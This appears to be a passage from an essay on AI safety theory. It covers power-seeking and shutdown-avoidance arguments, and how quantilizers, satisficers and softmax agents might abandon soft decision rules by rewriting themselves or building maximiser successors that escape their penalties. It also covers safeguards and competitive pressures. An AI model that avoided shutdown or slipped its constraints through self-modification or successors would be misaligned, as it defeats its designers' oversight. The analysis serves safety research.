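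The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If the robot had ten such states instead of one way of being off, the same calculation would put it in Dreamland 77 per cent of the time. Adding harmless states might then be an easy fix, but more plausibly a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states hardly differ and value them alike. In that case, the number of states was never good evidence about its behaviour. Defenders of the theorem can reasonably answer that the outcomes open to a working robot do differ in ways that matter to most goals, though this answer relies on a judgement about which goals are likely as well as on the count.

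Avoiding shutdown also doesn't amount to taking power from people. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem doesn't show how much harm an agent would accept to keep its options open. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

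Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their result is no cause for concern if the agent's goals match people's interests, or if its decisions aren't retargetable. It also matters whether a rule is retargetable over actions or over final outcomes. Suppose that four of the five possible first moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* were fatal, and only climbing down the ladder was safe. A rule based on the value of the moves themselves would usually pick a fatal one, while a rule based on the value of the final screen would usually pick the ladder, because a living player can reach far more screens.

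Their best argument for taking the result seriously is that the flexibility that makes a training method useful would also let a mistaken reward direct a system towards outcomes that require power. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never leaves the game's first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to the others. A better algorithm explores more rooms and can learn to collect whatever its designers reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want systems that they can direct to many tasks.

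The proof for quantilizers assumes an even base distribution over the options. Suppose instead that the base distribution comes from people who switch off 97 per cent of the time when asked, and reach each of the other three outcomes 1 per cent of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double the chance of any outcome, so it stays on no more than 6 per cent of the time under any of the 24 assignments. A softmax robot with β = 1 stays on up to 24 per cent of the time. The protection comes from the base distribution, so a soft rule without a good base distribution does not protect against the robot staying on.

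### Becoming a maximiser to meet a threshold

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build other agents could abandon its soft rule. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. If one of the satisficer's plans is good enough, a maximiser with the same utility function could carry out that plan or a better one, so becoming a maximiser is good enough too. It is also easier than the original plan when that plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

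A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer is on a game show and needs an expected total of 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it first turned itself into a maximiser, it would hold out for the 10, which raises the expected total to 9.

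The agent could get the same result without rewriting itself by choosing a complete plan before the toss and keeping to it. Armstrong accepts this, but adds that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. It does so only when the threshold is high. With a threshold of 8.5, both plans pass, so the agent has no need to maximise.

In that easier case, the satisficer has no reason to become a maximiser and no reason to avoid it, so "want" is too strong a word. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Reflective stability*. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it would approve of building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser.

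Extra conditions can have odd results. Armstrong considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold for ever. Once the agent had passed the threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that it could never learn anything that lowered its estimate. A ban on building maximisers would be too narrow. Readers pointed out that a satisficer might build a machine that gathers resources and carries on after the satisficer has what it needs. Such a machine, for example a factory that copies itself, could be very dangerous without maximising anything.

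### The same option under other rules

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to build a maximiser as the people it imitates, the same bound that applies to any other plan. If they would build one once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. The bound doesn't cover what the maximiser does afterwards, so all the harm it causes has to be counted as hidden harm from the decision to build it.

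The bound is less reassuring when building an optimiser is a common way to do the task. Programmers who schedule deliveries, for example, often write software that searches for the shortest route. If 30 per cent of them do, and their plans score best, a 0.3-quantilizer will always write such software. This may be harmless, since the programmers' own software rarely causes disasters, but only if the quantilizer's software is as limited as theirs.

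A softmax agent has no comparable cap, and its penalty for diverging from the base distribution can give it a reason to hand its work to a maximiser. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step the base distribution chooses evenly among ten actions, one worth 1 and the others worth nothing. With β = 1 and no discounting, doing the task itself is worth 15.9 to the agent under the soft Bellman equation. A maximiser would earn 100. If the penalty doesn't cover the maximiser's actions, it applies only to the decision to build it, and if the base distribution would make that decision once in a million attempts, the penalty is 13.8. Building the maximiser is then worth 86.2, so the softmax agent does so almost every time. Designers could extend the penalty to the actions of any successor, but they would have to define which systems count as successors.

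An aspiration planner has a reason not to hand over control to a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the target. If a household robot aims for 2.5 apples and its successor always buys 6, the robot has missed its target. But the robot could choose at random between building a maximiser and building a minimiser, with odds that make the average 2.5. It could also build something that obtains 2.5 apples by force. The target permits both, so the planner's other safety criteria must prevent them.

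One proposed safeguard for quantilizers is to penalise plans that give the agent much more power than its designers expect. The penalty would use attainable utility preservation, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops as a way to limit side effects. The agent gets its normal reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could perform other tasks. Even when those tasks were randomly generated, this method led to cautious behaviour in small grid worlds, and it also worked in more complex simulated environments. Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking. It could also fail to penalise an agent for creating a powerful successor, because a successor that ignores the agent's instructions may leave the agent's own abilities unchanged.

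### Can an agent have a reason to stay soft?

Some fixed plan always has at least as much expected utility as a random mixture of plans, so an agent that values only expected utility usually has a reason to rewrite itself to remove its randomness.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes an agent for which this isn't so. The agent believes that its utility function U contains errors that nobody can ever correct. All it knows about them is that their average size under the base distribution p is at most k. It judges each policy π by the worst true utility compatible with this belief, which is

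Σ π(a) × U(a) − k × max over a of [ π(a) / p(a) ].

The second term accounts for the worst case, in which all the error falls on the action whose probability the policy has increased most. The policy with the best worst case is a quantilizer. In the earlier uniform example with k = 0.02, a 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed an average of at least 0.8, while a maximiser is guaranteed nothing. The agent would therefore see becoming a maximiser as a loss, however intelligent it was.

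Other beliefs about the errors lead to other rules. If the agent knows a limit on the errors' mean square, its best policy has the same form as the chi-squared rule. If it knows that no error exceeds some limit, the worst case lowers every plan's value by the same amount, so the agent maximises over the plans the base distribution allows.

To stay consistent over time, such an agent has to consider what it would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its designers care about speed or quiet, and judges each plan by the worse of the two scores. It tosses a coin. Heads gives 10 for speed and 0 for quiet. Tails lets it choose between a balanced route, worth 6 on both, and a quiet route, worth 0 for speed and 10 for quiet. Before the toss, the quiet route gives an average of 5 on both measures, while the balanced route gives 8 for speed but only 3 for quiet,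 so the robot should plan on the quiet route. If the coin lands tails and the robot ignores the heads outcome, it will switch to the balanced route. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives an updating rule that prevents such reversals and proves that the agent then has no reason to replace its objective. But the rule requires the agent to keep track of every branch it didn't take.

This refutes the claim that no intelligent agent could remain a quantilizer, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one that does. Adding a random draw to a system with a normal utility function doesn't give it the belief that makes the draw worthwhile. Even an agent with that belief would lose its reason to quantilize in this way if it later concluded that people could correct its utility function after all.

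An agent without that belief might still keep its rule. The argument that it will remove its randomness assumes that it maximises when it chooses its own code. If it quantilizes that choice too, it removes the randomness at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. The danger then comes from any part of the system that the rule doesn't cover, such as a search that tests changes to the code and keeps the best-scoring version.

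### Soft agents among maximisers

An agent that keeps its softer rule could still lose to agents that maximise. Suppose a maximiser and a softer rival start with equal resources, and in each round of investment the maximiser's grow by 10 per cent and the rival's by 9 per cent. After 50 rounds the maximiser has 1.6 times as much as its rival, and after 250 rounds almost ten times as much.

This assumes that the maximiser's scores are good enough for it to avoid ruin. If a flaw in them gives it a 1 per cent chance of ruin in each round, it has only an 8 per cent chance of surviving all 250 rounds, and on average it ends up with less than its softer rival. In a large market, though, the rival's safety may not help it much, because about eight of every 100 such maximisers would survive, each almost ten times the rival's size. The failures might also harm other people more than they harm the agents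 that caused them.

Competition can turn some planners with soft rules into maximisers. If a rival takes resources that an aspiration planner needs, the planner's target may become unachievable. A planner that then aims for the nearest achievable value becomes a maximiser in the middle of a conflict. The same can happen to a satisficer that does its best whenever it can't reach its threshold. A quantilizer doesn't react this way, but its operators may respond to competition by lowering q.

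Modest goals can also help an agent avoid conflict. One of Armstrong's readers suggests that a satisficer might prefer to make small requests that others are likely to grant, because an attempt to take over would provoke opposition and might fail. This is plausible when the threshold is low and other agents are strong enough to resist, but it is less reassuring if the agent could take over with little risk.

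### Does a soft agent have to last?

Some supporters of soft rules don't expect them to work indefinitely. They want an AI system that can safely help with research into making AI systems do what people intend. The soft agent would need to stay safe and useful only until that research produced a better solution, which people could then use to build more powerful systems. It might never have to survive centuries of competition or many rounds of redesign.

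The main objection is that many small steps could still take such a project far from safe behaviour. One cause is that the quantilizer's risk grows over many decisions. Another is that the base distribution describes what people do in familiar situations, and the agent's own work changes those situations. Fewer human examples then apply, so the system that predicts human behaviour has to extrapolate more.

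Standards can also shift. Suppose the agent helps design its successor, which helps design the next, and reviewers compare each version only with the one before. If each takes 10 per cent more risk than its predecessor, no single change looks alarming, but after thirty rounds the risk is about 17 times the original. Reviewers could instead compare every version with the first, limit the number of rounds, and check each result themselves before the agent builds on it. These precautions would slow the work, and the first version may be a poor guide to problems that only appear later.

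An agent this cautious may also be unable to do anything decisive, such as removing the danger from other groups' unsafe AI projects. By one very rough rule of thumb, a 0.001-quantilizer over human policies is about as capable as the best person in a thousand. Hardly anyone could stop all unsafe AI projects alone, so a quantilizer would need such a small q that its bound offered no protection.

The best reply is that a decisive result can come from a lot of ordinary work. Suppose a research programme consists of 10,000 problems, and a good team solves each one in one attempt in ten. If the proxy can recognise solutions, a 0.1-quantilizer could solve nearly all of them, with at most ten times the hidden harm of the team's attempts. But that limit holds for the whole programme only if the harms from separate results add up. If the results are decisive only when combined, the danger may also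 come only from combining them, and limiting the harm from each result would then do little to limit the harm from the whole programme.
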